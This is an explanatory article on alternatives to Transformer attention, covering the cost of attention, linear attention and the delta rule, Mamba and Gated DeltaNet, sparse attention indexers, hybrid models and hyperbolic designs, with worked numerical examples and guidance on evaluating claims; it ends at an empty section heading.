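# Alternatives to Transformer Attention and How Their Claims Are Evaluated

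## What attention does, what it costs and what is claimed for its replacements

A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central operation is attention, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from the positions before it. Attention works very well, but it requires a lot of computing resources when texts are long, so researchers have proposed many replacements. Some keep a memory of constant size, some read only selected positions, and some carry out the calculation in a curved space. Judging them requires knowing what attention computes and why it needs so many resources for long texts.

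### From text to hidden vectors

Software first splits a text into tokens, words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe stacks of 12 to 96 or more blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the current vector at each position, called a hidden vector. The model uses the last hidden vector at each position to compute the probabilities for the next token.

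In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next token. To write text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

In training, the model does the same task, predicting each token of an existing text. For each prediction, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its layers, to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

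Good predictions often depend on words some distance back. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road. Attention is the part of the Transformer that connects words like these, which a network that handled each token alone could not do.

### The attention formula, worked by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer and the form of attention that most models still use. An attention layer multiplies each hidden vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors. The query represents the position that is gathering information. The key represents a position as a candidate to gather from, and the value is what that position contributes if chosen. For position i, the layer computes

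weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

where q, k and v are queries, keys and values, d is the number of entries in a key, and both sums run over positions up to and including i. The dot product q · k multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing exponentials by their sum is the softmax function; it turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The √d is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a region where training barely moves it. Stopping the sums at i is the causal mask. Without it the model could read the next token during training instead of predicting it.

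This example uses the three-token text "roses are red", where each key has four entries and the query at "red" is (1, 1, 1, 1). All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roses | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| are | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| red | (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

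The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output at "red" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5), or about (7.9, 2.1). Most of it comes from "roses", whose key matched the query best. Another learned matrix converts this output to the length of the hidden vector, and the layer adds the result to that vector.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on word order, so swapping the first two rows leaves the output the same. Transformers therefore need position information separately, and Vaswani and colleagues supplied it by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors. They also ran eight copies of the operation, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer, with separate matrices, because a single average blurs together information that the model may need to keep apart.

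### The two costs

In the example, the first position needs one score, the second needs two and the third needs three. A text of n tokens therefore needs 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 scores in each head. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and about 512 million for 32,000, so a text 32 times as long takes roughly a thousand times the work. Attention over every earlier position is called full attention, and its total computation grows with the square of the length.

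Vaswani and colleagues compared attention with a recurrent layer, the older design, which reads tokens one after another and updates a memory of constant size. For n tokens and a hidden vector of length D, they estimated that attention takes n² × D operations and a recurrent layer n × D², a ratio of n/D. Attention therefore needed less computation in the translation systems of 2017, where sentences were typically much shorter than the vector's 512 entries. With 32,000 tokens and a vector of 4,096 entries, the same formulas, which ignore constant factors, give attention about eight times as much computation as the recurrent layer. The effect on the whole model depends on attention's share of the total computation, which varies with the number of layers and the width of the feedforward part, as Singh (2026) points out in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention designs.

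Attention also takes up memory when a trained model generates text. To produce token 1,001, each attention layer needs the keys and values of the previous 1,000 tokens. These never change, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from altering earlier ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by the same amount with every token, and the model has to read all of it to produce the next one.

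*Beyond Standard LLMs* (Raschka) calculates the memory that one attention layer needs for its keys and values as texts processed at once × tokens × heads × entries per head × 2 × bytes per number, where the 2 covers keys and values. One text of 32,768 tokens, with 32 heads of 128 entries and two bytes per number, needs 512 MiB. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure and compares it with a linear recurrent layer, a modern relative of the older recurrent design. That layer's state has 30 heads of 96 × 192 numbers and takes up 1.05 MiB, however long the text is.

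The ratio is 485 to 1, but it depends on the comparison. Many Transformers let several heads share keys and values. With eight sets of keys and values instead of 32, the cache shrinks to 128 MiB. If the layer also attends to only the latest 4,096 tokens, the cache shrinks to 16 MiB, about 15 times the size of the fixed-size state. Olmo Hybrid also keeps attention in one layer out of four, so it saves roughly three quarters of the cache compared with a model that uses full attention throughout, far less than the 99.8 percent implied by the 485-to-1 ratio.

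### Why attention prevailed after 2017

Recurrent networks were the standard for language before the Transformer, and they already needed relatively little computation on long texts. But they were slow to train because a classical recurrent layer cannot process token 500 before it has finished token 499, so a text of n tokens takes n steps in sequence. Attention computes all positions at once during training, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips built to do thousands of multiplications simultaneously. In translation from English to German, the smaller of Vaswani and colleagues' two models scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, had scored 26.36 and had taken about 23 times as much computation to train.

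Attention also gives direct access to any earlier token. In a recurrent network, information from the first word must persist through 499 memory updates to reach the five-hundredth, whereas an attention layer connects the two words in a single step. Vaswani and colleagues argued that short paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

The third advantage came later, from engineering. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and early attention kernels wrote the whole table of scores to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by splitting the calculation into blocks small enough for the fast memory next to the processing units. Softmax weights depend on every score, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales the partial result as each block comes in. This gives exactly the same result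 as before. In a test on a GPT-2 model with texts of 1,024 tokens, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, because the kernel recomputes some results instead of storing them. Traffic to the slow memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Extra memory now grew only in proportion to the length of the text, though the arithmetic stayed quadratic.

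That result weakened the case for many existing replacements. By 2022 researchers had published many approximations that used far fewer operations than attention, but Dao and colleagues observed that many ran no faster in practice because their designers had counted arithmetic and neglected memory traffic. Some were faster on sequences longer than about 1,000 tokens.

Attention kernels have kept improving. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach et al., 2026) reaches up to 71 percent of the theoretical peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. The chip multiplies matrices so fast that computing the exponentials in the softmax can take as long, so the kernel moves some of that work to other circuits. A few months later, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) gained another 7.3 percent on average across 24 test cases.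 A new design has to compete with this tuning. If it halves the arithmetic but runs at 20 percent of peak speed, it is slower than attention at 71 percent.

### Five kinds of claim, and the evidence each needs

Papers on replacements often make several claims at once, and each claim needs its own evidence. Merrill and colleagues, for example, report lower memory use. They also report that Olmo Hybrid matched a comparable Transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 49 percent fewer training tokens, and that hybrids can solve formal problems that neither of their components can solve alone. Claims in the literature fall into five kinds: lower computation or memory use, equal or better quality, particular abilities, better representation of structure, and easier interpretation.

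Evidence that a replacement uses less time or memory than attention should come from measurements on named hardware, at a stated text length, against the fastest attention kernel available for that hardware. Operation counts alone are weak evidence, as the attention approximations of the early 2020s showed.

*Equal or better quality* usually refers to prediction, most often measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and two perplexities are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. A quality claim requires a matched comparison, in which the new design and the baseline (the existing method it is compared with) have the same data,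 model size, compute and tuning effort, so that any difference can be attributed to the design.

Published scores rarely meet that standard. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) lists an MMLU score of 29.5 for a one-billion-parameter version of Griffin, which mixes short-range attention with recurrence, and 60.9 for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a Transformer. That gap is very weak evidence about attention, because the models also differ in size and training data. Fichtl and colleagues offer their table only as a rough overview.

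Training starts from random parameters and usually takes its data in random order, both generated from a number called the random seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with somewhat different scores, so a narrow win in a single run may be luck. Researchers can account for this by training each design with several seeds and reporting the spread of scores.

The *abilities* that designers claim are mostly recall (retrieving an item from earlier in the text), state tracking (keeping a correct record of something that changes at each step) and reasoning. A theorem can establish that some setting of a design's parameters solves a task, or that none does. Training may not find such a setting even when one exists, so a positive claim also needs trained models that succeed on new cases, preferably longer than those they were trained on.

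Claims about *structure* come mainly from designs built on curved spaces, whose proponents argue that such spaces suit certain data, such as tree-like hierarchies. The relevant experiment is an ablation, which removes or replaces one component to see how much of the result depended on it. In this case, the ablation replaces the curved space with an equally well-tuned flat one and changes nothing else. If the advantage on tree-like data remains, the curvature did not produce it.

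The claim of *easier interpretation* dates from the original Transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models", since anyone can print out the weights. In the worked example "roses" has a weight of 0.67, but this does not show that the model relied on "roses", because a later layer may discard what that position contributed. Singh warns against taking visible weights for a causal explanation. Researchers get better evidence by using their explanation to predict what will happen when they alter part of the network, and then altering it. Expert ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. Singh scored 21 methods for efficiency, expressiveness and interpretability, then simulated errors of up to one point in the scores. On average, a method's rank moved by more than one place in about two thirds of the simulations.

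Reproduction makes all five kinds of claim more credible. It means that people who did not invent the method repeat the experiment from the published code or description and get the same result. Inventors know their own design best and have good reason to tune it more than the baseline, often without noticing. An outside group is less likely to have that bias.

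## Fixed-size memory, sparse attention and hybrid models

Most replacements for full attention save resources in one of two ways. Linear recurrent layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size state, while sparse attention keeps every token but reads only some of them. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. The recurrent designs differ mainly in how they make room for new information, and a few lines of algebra are enough to compare them.

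### Linear attention

The softmax prevents an attention layer from summarising its past. Each weight contains exp(q · k), and rewriting that exponential as a product of one part computed from the query and another computed from the key would take infinitely long vectors. Every new query therefore has to meet every old key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a similarity that does split, φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple function that the layer applies to each vector separately:

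output(i) = Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qᵢ) · φ(kⱼ)

The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sums:

output(i) = Sᵢ φ(qᵢ) / (zᵢ · φ(qᵢ)), with Sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Here v φ(k)ᵀ is an outer product, a table containing the product of each entry of the value v with each entry of φ(k). S is the sum of these tables. Each new token adds a table to S and a vector to z, but the dimensions of S and z stay the same.

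In the "roses are red" example, regrouping doesn't change the result. If φ leaves its input unchanged, the three outer products add up to a matrix with rows (15, 15, 15, 5) and (15, 15, −5, −15), and multiplying it by the query (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (50, 10). Going token by token, the sum is 4 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 2 × (5, 5), which is also (50, 10). Dividing by the total score of 6 gives (8.3, 1.7), compared with (7.9, 2.1) under softmax. The matrix has eight numbers regardless of how many tokens have been processed.

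Linear attention is thus a different operation from softmax attention, whereas FlashAttention computes the same one faster. Katharopoulos and colleagues chose a φ that is always positive, so that the weights are too, and reported generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Their analysis assumes a Transformer whose cost per new token grows with the square of the length, which is true only without a key-value cache, so the margin over a modern Transformer is smaller. Most later layers drop both φ and the denominator, leaving

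Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, output(t) = Sₜqₜ

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that this simpler version had a perplexity of 15.23 in a 125-million-parameter model, against 15.91 for the original. Even so, plain linear attention predicts language much worse than a Transformer does, according to *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024).

### The delta rule

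One reason is that linear attention can only add. Suppose a text gives the time of a meeting as 3 o'clock and later moves it to 5, and the layer produces the same key, (1, 0), both times. With a single number as the value, the state is a row of two numbers. It starts at (0, 0), becomes (3, 0) after the first write and (8, 0) after the second. A query of (1, 0) reads back 8, a time that appears nowhere in the text. (Softmax attention over two identical keys would return the average, 4, but position information normally makes the keys differ.)

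The delta rule, an error-correcting method from 1960, reads before it writes:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is the value the state currently returns for this key. The layer subtracts it from the new value and adds only the difference, scaled by a writing strength β between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. With β = 1, the first write stores 3. The second adds the difference between 5 and 3, so the state becomes (5, 0) and the query returns 5. With β = 0.5, the two writes would leave 1.5 and then 3.25.

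This repair works perfectly only if different keys are perpendicular. Suppose the next token writes 7 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The layer reads 0.6 × 5 = 3, finds a difference of 4 and adds 4 × (0.6, 0.8), which makes the state (7.4, 3.2). The new key now returns 7, but the key for the meeting returns 7.4 instead of 5. If keys have d entries, at most d of them can be perpendicular to one another. Yang and colleagues point out that such collisions become inevitable once a text needs more than d associations, and this limits recall in every layer of this kind.

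Training raises a separate problem, because each write depends on what the previous ones left behind. Rearranging the formula helps:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The old state now appears once, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the current token. The software can therefore cut the text into chunks, work out each chunk's combined effect with large matrix multiplications, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next. DeltaNet, a 2021 layer built on the delta rule, received little attention until an efficient algorithm of this type appeared in 2024.

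### State space models, from S4 to Mamba-3

Another line of work reached nearly the same formulas from control engineering. A state space model describes a system whose hidden state h changes continuously in response to an input x:

h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), y(t) = C · h(t)

A governs how the state changes when left alone, B how the input enters it, and C how the output y reads it. Text arrives one token at a time, so the layer advances in steps of size Δ. In the form that the Mamba models use, each step is

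hₜ = e^(ΔA) hₜ₋₁ + Δ B xₜ

With A = −1, a step of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state, and a step of 3 keeps about 5 percent.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026) traces how state-space models developed. S4 (2022) used the same A, B, C and Δ for every token, so it could not retain a name while ignoring a filler word. Mamba computes Δ, B and C from the current token. A small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged, while a large Δ clears much of it and writes the current token strongly. This input-dependent forgetting narrowed the gap with attention on language.

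Mamba-2 gave up some of that flexibility. It has a single decay factor for a whole head, where Mamba had many, and in exchange it can train with the matrix multiplications that GPUs do fastest. The simplification also exposed a connection with attention. Write α for e^(ΔA), and rename C, B and x as query, key and value. With the factor Δ folded into the key, the update becomes

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

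which is linear attention with decay. Writing out all the steps shows that token j contributes to the output at t with weight (αⱼ₊₁ × … × αₜ)(qₜ · kⱼ). Mamba-2 is therefore attention without the softmax, under a causal mask that contains products of decay factors where the usual mask has ones. If every α is 0.5 in the "roses are red" example, the scores 4, 0 and 2 become 1, 0 and 2, and the output is (20, 10) whether one computes it through the state or from the scores. The equivalence covers only this restricted form of attention. Mamba-2 also paid for its faster training: according to Lahoti and colleagues, it performs worse than the first Mamba when both have the same generation cost.

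The first of Mamba-3's three changes is to how the model writes to its memory. Mamba-2 adds only the current token's input at each step, while Mamba-3 adds a weighted mix of the current and previous inputs. Most recurrent layers also need a short convolution, a small filter that blends each token with its immediate neighbours. The new rule, together with learned constants added to B and C, makes that filter unnecessary. A 440-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 15.72 without the filter and 15.85 with it.

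Mamba-3 also rotates its state. A decay factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state, which doesn't help track whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. With complex numbers, the layer can rotate part of the state by half a circle each time it reads a 1, so that part points in its original direction after an even number of 1s and in the opposite direction after an odd number. Lahoti and colleagues implement this with little extra computation by rotating B and C, much as many Transformers rotate keys and queries to mark position, but in Mamba-3 the angle depends on the token.

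Mamba-3's remaining change makes use of hardware that would otherwise sit idle. When a Mamba layer generates text, it performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, whereas an Nvidia H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy. One Mamba-3 variant writes several inputs into the state at once, which allows up to four times the arithmetic with a similar delay per token, though its training kernels run about half as fast.

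Lahoti and colleagues' timings show that a fixed-size state saves time when generating text at long sequence lengths. Mamba-3 took a third longer than a one-billion-parameter Llama Transformer to read a prompt of 16,384 tokens. But the Transformer took almost seven times as long as Mamba-3 to both read the prompt and generate text. At 512 tokens, the total times for reading and generation were nearly equal.

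### Gated DeltaNet and its variants

Mamba-2 can't discard one association without fading all the others. DeltaNet can, but it has no quick way to clear the state when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues found signs of both weaknesses in 1.3-billion-parameter models that had to retrieve an item from a long text. With a passkey in 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 98.8 percent and Mamba-2 30.4. With a number in 4,000 tokens, the order reversed, and DeltaNet scored 18.6 percent and Mamba-2 56.2. Their combined layer, Gated DeltaNet, scored 91.8 and 92.2. Its update is

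Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

From left to right in the formula, αₜ shrinks the entire old state, the bracket erases a fraction βₜ of what remains under the current key, and the last term writes the same fraction of the new value. Suppose the state is (5, 7), holding 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1). A token arrives with key (1, 0), value 9, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Shrinking the state gives (4.5, 6.3), erasing half of the first entry gives (2.25, 6.3), and adding half of 9 gives (6.75, 6.3). The second entry changes only through the general decay. With α = 1 the formula is the plain delta rule, and as α approaches 0 the layer erases its old state and keeps only the new write. Merrill and colleagues double β in the erasing bracket, which lets a write reverse the sign of stored content and so helps with state tracking.

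Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Kimi Linear*, gives each entry of the key its own decay factor, so one part of the state can last for thousands of tokens while another fades almost at once. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the update reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the factors are equal, and notes that a single β still controls the whole write.

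*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relaxes that too. RWKV-7 has a separate decay and a separate erasing strength for every entry, and it can erase under one key while writing under another. To keep training stable, it holds every decay factor above about 0.55, so decay alone never removes more than about 45 percent of an entry in one step. Researchers are still working on how to separate erasing from writing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026), for example, proposes a second direction in which to erase.

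| Layer | State after each token | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | S + vkᵀ | Nothing |
| Mamba-2 | αS + vkᵀ | The same share of everything |
| DeltaNet | S(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Content under the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | Both of the above |
| Kimi Delta Attention | SD(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ | As Gated DeltaNet, with a decay factor for each key entry (D) |
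| RWKV-7 | S(W − r(a ∘ r)ᵀ) + vkᵀ | As above, with a separate removal key (r) and an erasing strength for each entry (a) |

In the table, S is the previous state, D and W are diagonal matrices of decay factors, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

### Layers that learn while they read

The delta rule is also a step of gradient descent. The state S can be treated as a small model that should return the value v when given the key k, with error ½‖Sk − v‖². The gradient of this error with respect to S, which is the direction in which the error grows fastest, is (Sk − v)kᵀ. Subtracting β times this gradient from S gives the delta rule. A layer of this kind therefore fits a small model to the text it is processing, while the network's ordinary parameters stay fixed after training.

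Sun and colleagues developed this idea into a general method called test-time training. An outer loop trains the whole network in the usual way, including the matrices that produce keys, values and queries. Inside each layer, an inner loop takes gradient steps on the state, even when a user is running the finished model. They proved that linear attention is the special case in which the inner model is a matrix that starts at zero and the layer computes every gradient at that starting point. This is why the meeting example gives 8. The layer measures both errors from an empty state, getting 3 and 5, and adds them without adjusting the second write for the first.

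Updating the gradient after every token would be slow, so Sun and colleagues update it every 16 tokens. In their 125-million-parameter model, using a new gradient point every 16 tokens instead of one for the whole 2,048-token text cut perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any of their modifications.

Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the matrix with a small two-layer neural network, which can store more complicated relations between keys and values. Both versions continued to predict better as the context grew to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving after 16,000. However, the neural network version spends a lot of time moving its larger state in and out of memory, and Sun and colleagues leave open whether the benefits will ever outweigh the running time.

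Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added two standard tools of neural network training to the inner loop:

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ, Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

M is the inner network and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its error on the current token, which Behrouz and colleagues call surprise. The factor α makes old content decay. U is a momentum term that carries a share η of each update over to the next, so a surprising token also causes the tokens just after it to be stored more strongly. Titans combines this memory with attention over a limited window, and Behrouz and colleagues report that it works on texts of more than two million tokens. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), other groups had trouble checking this because the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices open.

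The word "learning" can mislead here, because the inner model typically keeps nothing from one text after the software clears its memory for the next. *ATLAS* (2025) therefore prefers the term "test time memorization".

### Sparse attention and the cost of choosing

Sparse attention keeps individual keys and values instead of compressing them, and computes ordinary softmax attention over a subset. The simplest rule is a sliding window, such as the latest 4,096 tokens, which caps computation per token and cache size but excludes anything older. In 2019, Child and colleagues designed fixed patterns that reach further back, with total computation proportional to n√n. Because fixed patterns ignore content, they can miss relevant text. Reformer, from 2020, used hashing to group similar vectors and compared only those in the same group. This reduced computation to n log n scaling but required queries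 and keys to be identical.

Recent large models mostly learn what to select. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, describes a small additional network, the indexer, which gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

The sum runs over the indexer's heads, each with its own query q and weight w, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If two heads have weights of 0.5 and 1 and dot products of 4 and −3, the token scores 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 2. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

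DeepSeek's researchers started from a trained model with full attention. They first froze it and trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to match the distribution of the model's attention weights. They then turned on the selection and trained everything for another 944 billion tokens, so that the model could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. During this stage, the indexer still learned only from the attention weights, and the rest of the model learned from next-token prediction.

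The indexer has to score all the tokens to find the best 2,048, and it does so again for every new query. In a text of 131,072 tokens, full attention computes about 8.6 billion scores per head and the selected attention about 266 million, 32 times fewer. But each indexer head also computes 8.6 billion. These scores take much less computation, because the indexer has few heads, short vectors and low-precision numbers, but the total still grows with the square of the text's length. If, for illustration, the indexer needed a tenth as much computation per pair of tokens as the main attention, it would do about three times as much work as the selected attention, and the overall saving would be a factor of 7.6 instead of 32.

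According to *ADIndex* (2026), the computation per new token grows linearly with text length during generation, because the indexer still scans the whole text while the main attention reads a constant number of tokens. At long lengths, the indexer accounts for most of the decoding time, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026). Its method lets a layer use the selection from the previous indexer layer, so that the layer's attention need not wait for its own indexer. *IndexCache* (2026) reuses selections across layers, *HISA* (2026) replaces the full scan with a hierarchical search, and *AttentionIndex* (2026) looks up likely candidates in an approximate index. An approximate search can miss tokens that the full scan would have found, so evaluating it requires both its speed and the share of the original selection that it recovers.

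Learned selection doesn't shrink the key-value cache the way a sliding window does, because any token may become relevant later, so its key and value have to remain available.

### Hybrids and the three-to-one ratio

A fixed-size state loses some details, so hybrid models include a few attention layers to retrieve them. A common arrangement repeats three linear recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid this way, with Gated DeltaNet as the recurrent layer. An online summary of *Kimi Linear* gives the same ratio for that model, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' report that the cache shrinks by up to 75 percent.

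The ratio of attention to recurrent layers largely determines memory use, because the attention layers take up nearly all of it. With the layer sizes from the Olmo Hybrid comparison, a 32-layer hybrid needs 8 × 512 + 24 × 1.05, or about 4,121 MiB, and the 24 recurrent layers account for less than one percent of that. Shrinking or even doubling their states would barely change the total. The cache still grows with the text, at a quarter of the rate of a model with attention in all 32 layers. Designers can avoid this growth by using sliding-window attention, as Yang and colleagues did in some of their hybrids, but the model then loses direct access to older tokens.

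Hybrids can also work with ratios other than three recurrent layers to one attention layer. Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter hybrids with five recurrent layers for each attention layer, which reduces the cache to a sixth of that of a Transformer with the same number of layers. On SWDE, a test of extracting facts from documents, pure Mamba-3 scored 28.5, a Transformer scored 48.9, and the Mamba-3 hybrid scored 58.5.

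Recurrent layers can also supply a hybrid with information about token order, because they process tokens in sequence. Both Lahoti and colleagues' hybrids and the released Olmo Hybrid leave explicit position information out of their attention layers. Small design details can matter as much as the ratio of recurrent to attention layers. When Lahoti and colleagues added a normalisation step, which rescales vectors, to the recurrent layers of their hybrid, its success rate at finding a passkey in texts twice as long as its training texts rose from 36 to 100 percent. The same step lowered its score on FDA, another document test, from 65.9 to 52.4.

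## Designs built on geometry and manifolds

Geometric designs change the space in which a model compares and combines vectors, or restrict the values that some part of the network can take. Recurrent and sparse layers, by contrast, change how much of a text a model stores or reads. Papers on geometric designs often use the term "manifold", which means a space that looks flat close up but may be curved as a whole, like the surface of the Earth. Flat space is also a manifold, so the term alone gives little information about what a design does.

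### Room for trees

Much of the interest in curved space comes from tree-like hierarchies, such as animal species grouped into families and orders. If every node in a tree has three children, there are 3 nodes one step from the root and 59,049 ten steps away. A circle of radius 10 on a flat sheet has a circumference of 2π × 10, or about 63, so 59,049 nodes around it would be very crowded.

Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature, so it bends like a saddle at every point. With a curvature of −1, a circle of radius r has a circumference of 2π sinh(r), where sinh(r) = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. At radius 10, the circumference is about 69,000, enough to give each of the 59,049 nodes slightly more than one unit of length.

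The Poincaré model draws the whole hyperbolic plane inside a circle of radius 1. The distance between points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2|u − v|² / ((1 − |u|²)(1 − |v|²)))

where arcosh is the inverse of cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. The denominator shrinks towards the edge of the drawing, so small gaps there stand for long distances. A point drawn 0.9 from the centre has a hyperbolic distance of about 2.9 from it, and a point drawn at 0.999 has a distance of about 7.6.

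Distortion measures how unevenly a placement stretches a tree. The ratio for each pair of nodes is their distance in the space divided by the number of steps between them in the tree. The distortion is the largest ratio divided by the smallest, so a perfect placement has a distortion of 1.

In a tree whose root has three children, each child is one step from the root and two steps from each of the others. On a flat sheet, three evenly spaced children at distance 1 from the root are 1.73 apart, which gives a distortion of 2/1.73, or 1.15. Enlarging the drawing doesn't change this, because every distance grows by the same factor. In the hyperbolic plane, longer edges reduce the distortion. With edges of length 5, the children are 9.71 apart instead of 10, a distortion of 1.03. With edges of length 10, they are 19.71 apart instead of 20, a distortion of about 1.01. The shortest path between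 two children bends towards the root, much as the path in the tree goes through it. Any finite tree can be embedded in the hyperbolic plane this way, with a distortion arbitrarily close to 1.

Two things weaken the case for using hyperbolic space in language models. First, flat space has much more room in higher dimensions. A thousand dimensions can hold a parent node's thousand children at right angles with a distortion of only 1.41, and the distortion increases slowly for deeper trees. The hidden vectors of large models often have thousands of entries. Second, hyperbolic positions are hard to store precisely. A point at hyperbolic distance 20 from the centre of the Poincaré disk is about 0.000000004 from the edge in the disk's own coordinates, and 32-bit numbers round its position to the edge itself.

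### Attention in hyperbolic space

In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) built language models that keep their hidden vectors in hyperbolic space throughout. They chose the Lorentz model, another description of the same space, partly because it is more stable in training. It adds a coordinate t to each vector s and requires that −t² + |s|² = 1/K, where K is the curvature, which is negative. With K = −1 and a single entry in s, the points (t, s) = (1, 0) and (3.76, 3.63) meet this condition and are a hyperbolic distance of 2 apart.

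Hyperbolic attention replaces the dot product of query and key with a distance:

weight(i, j) = exp(−D(qᵢ, kⱼ)² / √m) / Σₗ exp(−D(qᵢ, kₗ)² / √m)

Here D is the Lorentzian distance and √m adjusts for the length of the vectors. The nearest keys get the largest weights. The layer then has to average the values without leaving the curved space. The plain average of the two points above is (2.38, 1.81), which does not satisfy the condition. Dividing both entries by √(2.38² − 1.81²), about 1.54, gives (1.54, 1.18), exactly halfway between the two points.

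He and colleagues also built hyperbolic versions of the other parts of a modern Transformer, including position rotations, normalisation and a compressed key-value cache. The cache stores short vectors from which the layer rebuilds keys and values. The layer still compares every query with every earlier key, so the computation remains quadratic in sequence length.

In the larger of HELM's two designs, each feedforward layer contains several alternative networks, called experts, and the model selects a few for each token. Each expert works in a hyperbolic space with its own curvature, initially between −0.1 and −2. These spaces differ only in scale. A space of curvature −0.1 is a space of curvature −1 enlarged about 3.2 times, and HELM moves a vector from one to the other by multiplying it by a constant.

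As part of the case for HELM, He et al. estimated the local curvature around token vectors in existing language models, using 1,000 text samples, and found mostly negative values that varied widely. They infer that text has a hierarchical structure that flat space captures poorly. But the models they measured were built in flat space, so the finding is equally good evidence that ordinary networks can arrange tokens in a tree-like way without hyperbolic layers. Only a matched comparison can show whether the curved space adds anything. They report modest gains over flat models trained on the same 5 billion tokens. Training became unstable at one billion parameters when the model learned all the coordinates of its word vectors, so they had it learn only s and calculate t.

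### The Grassmann layer

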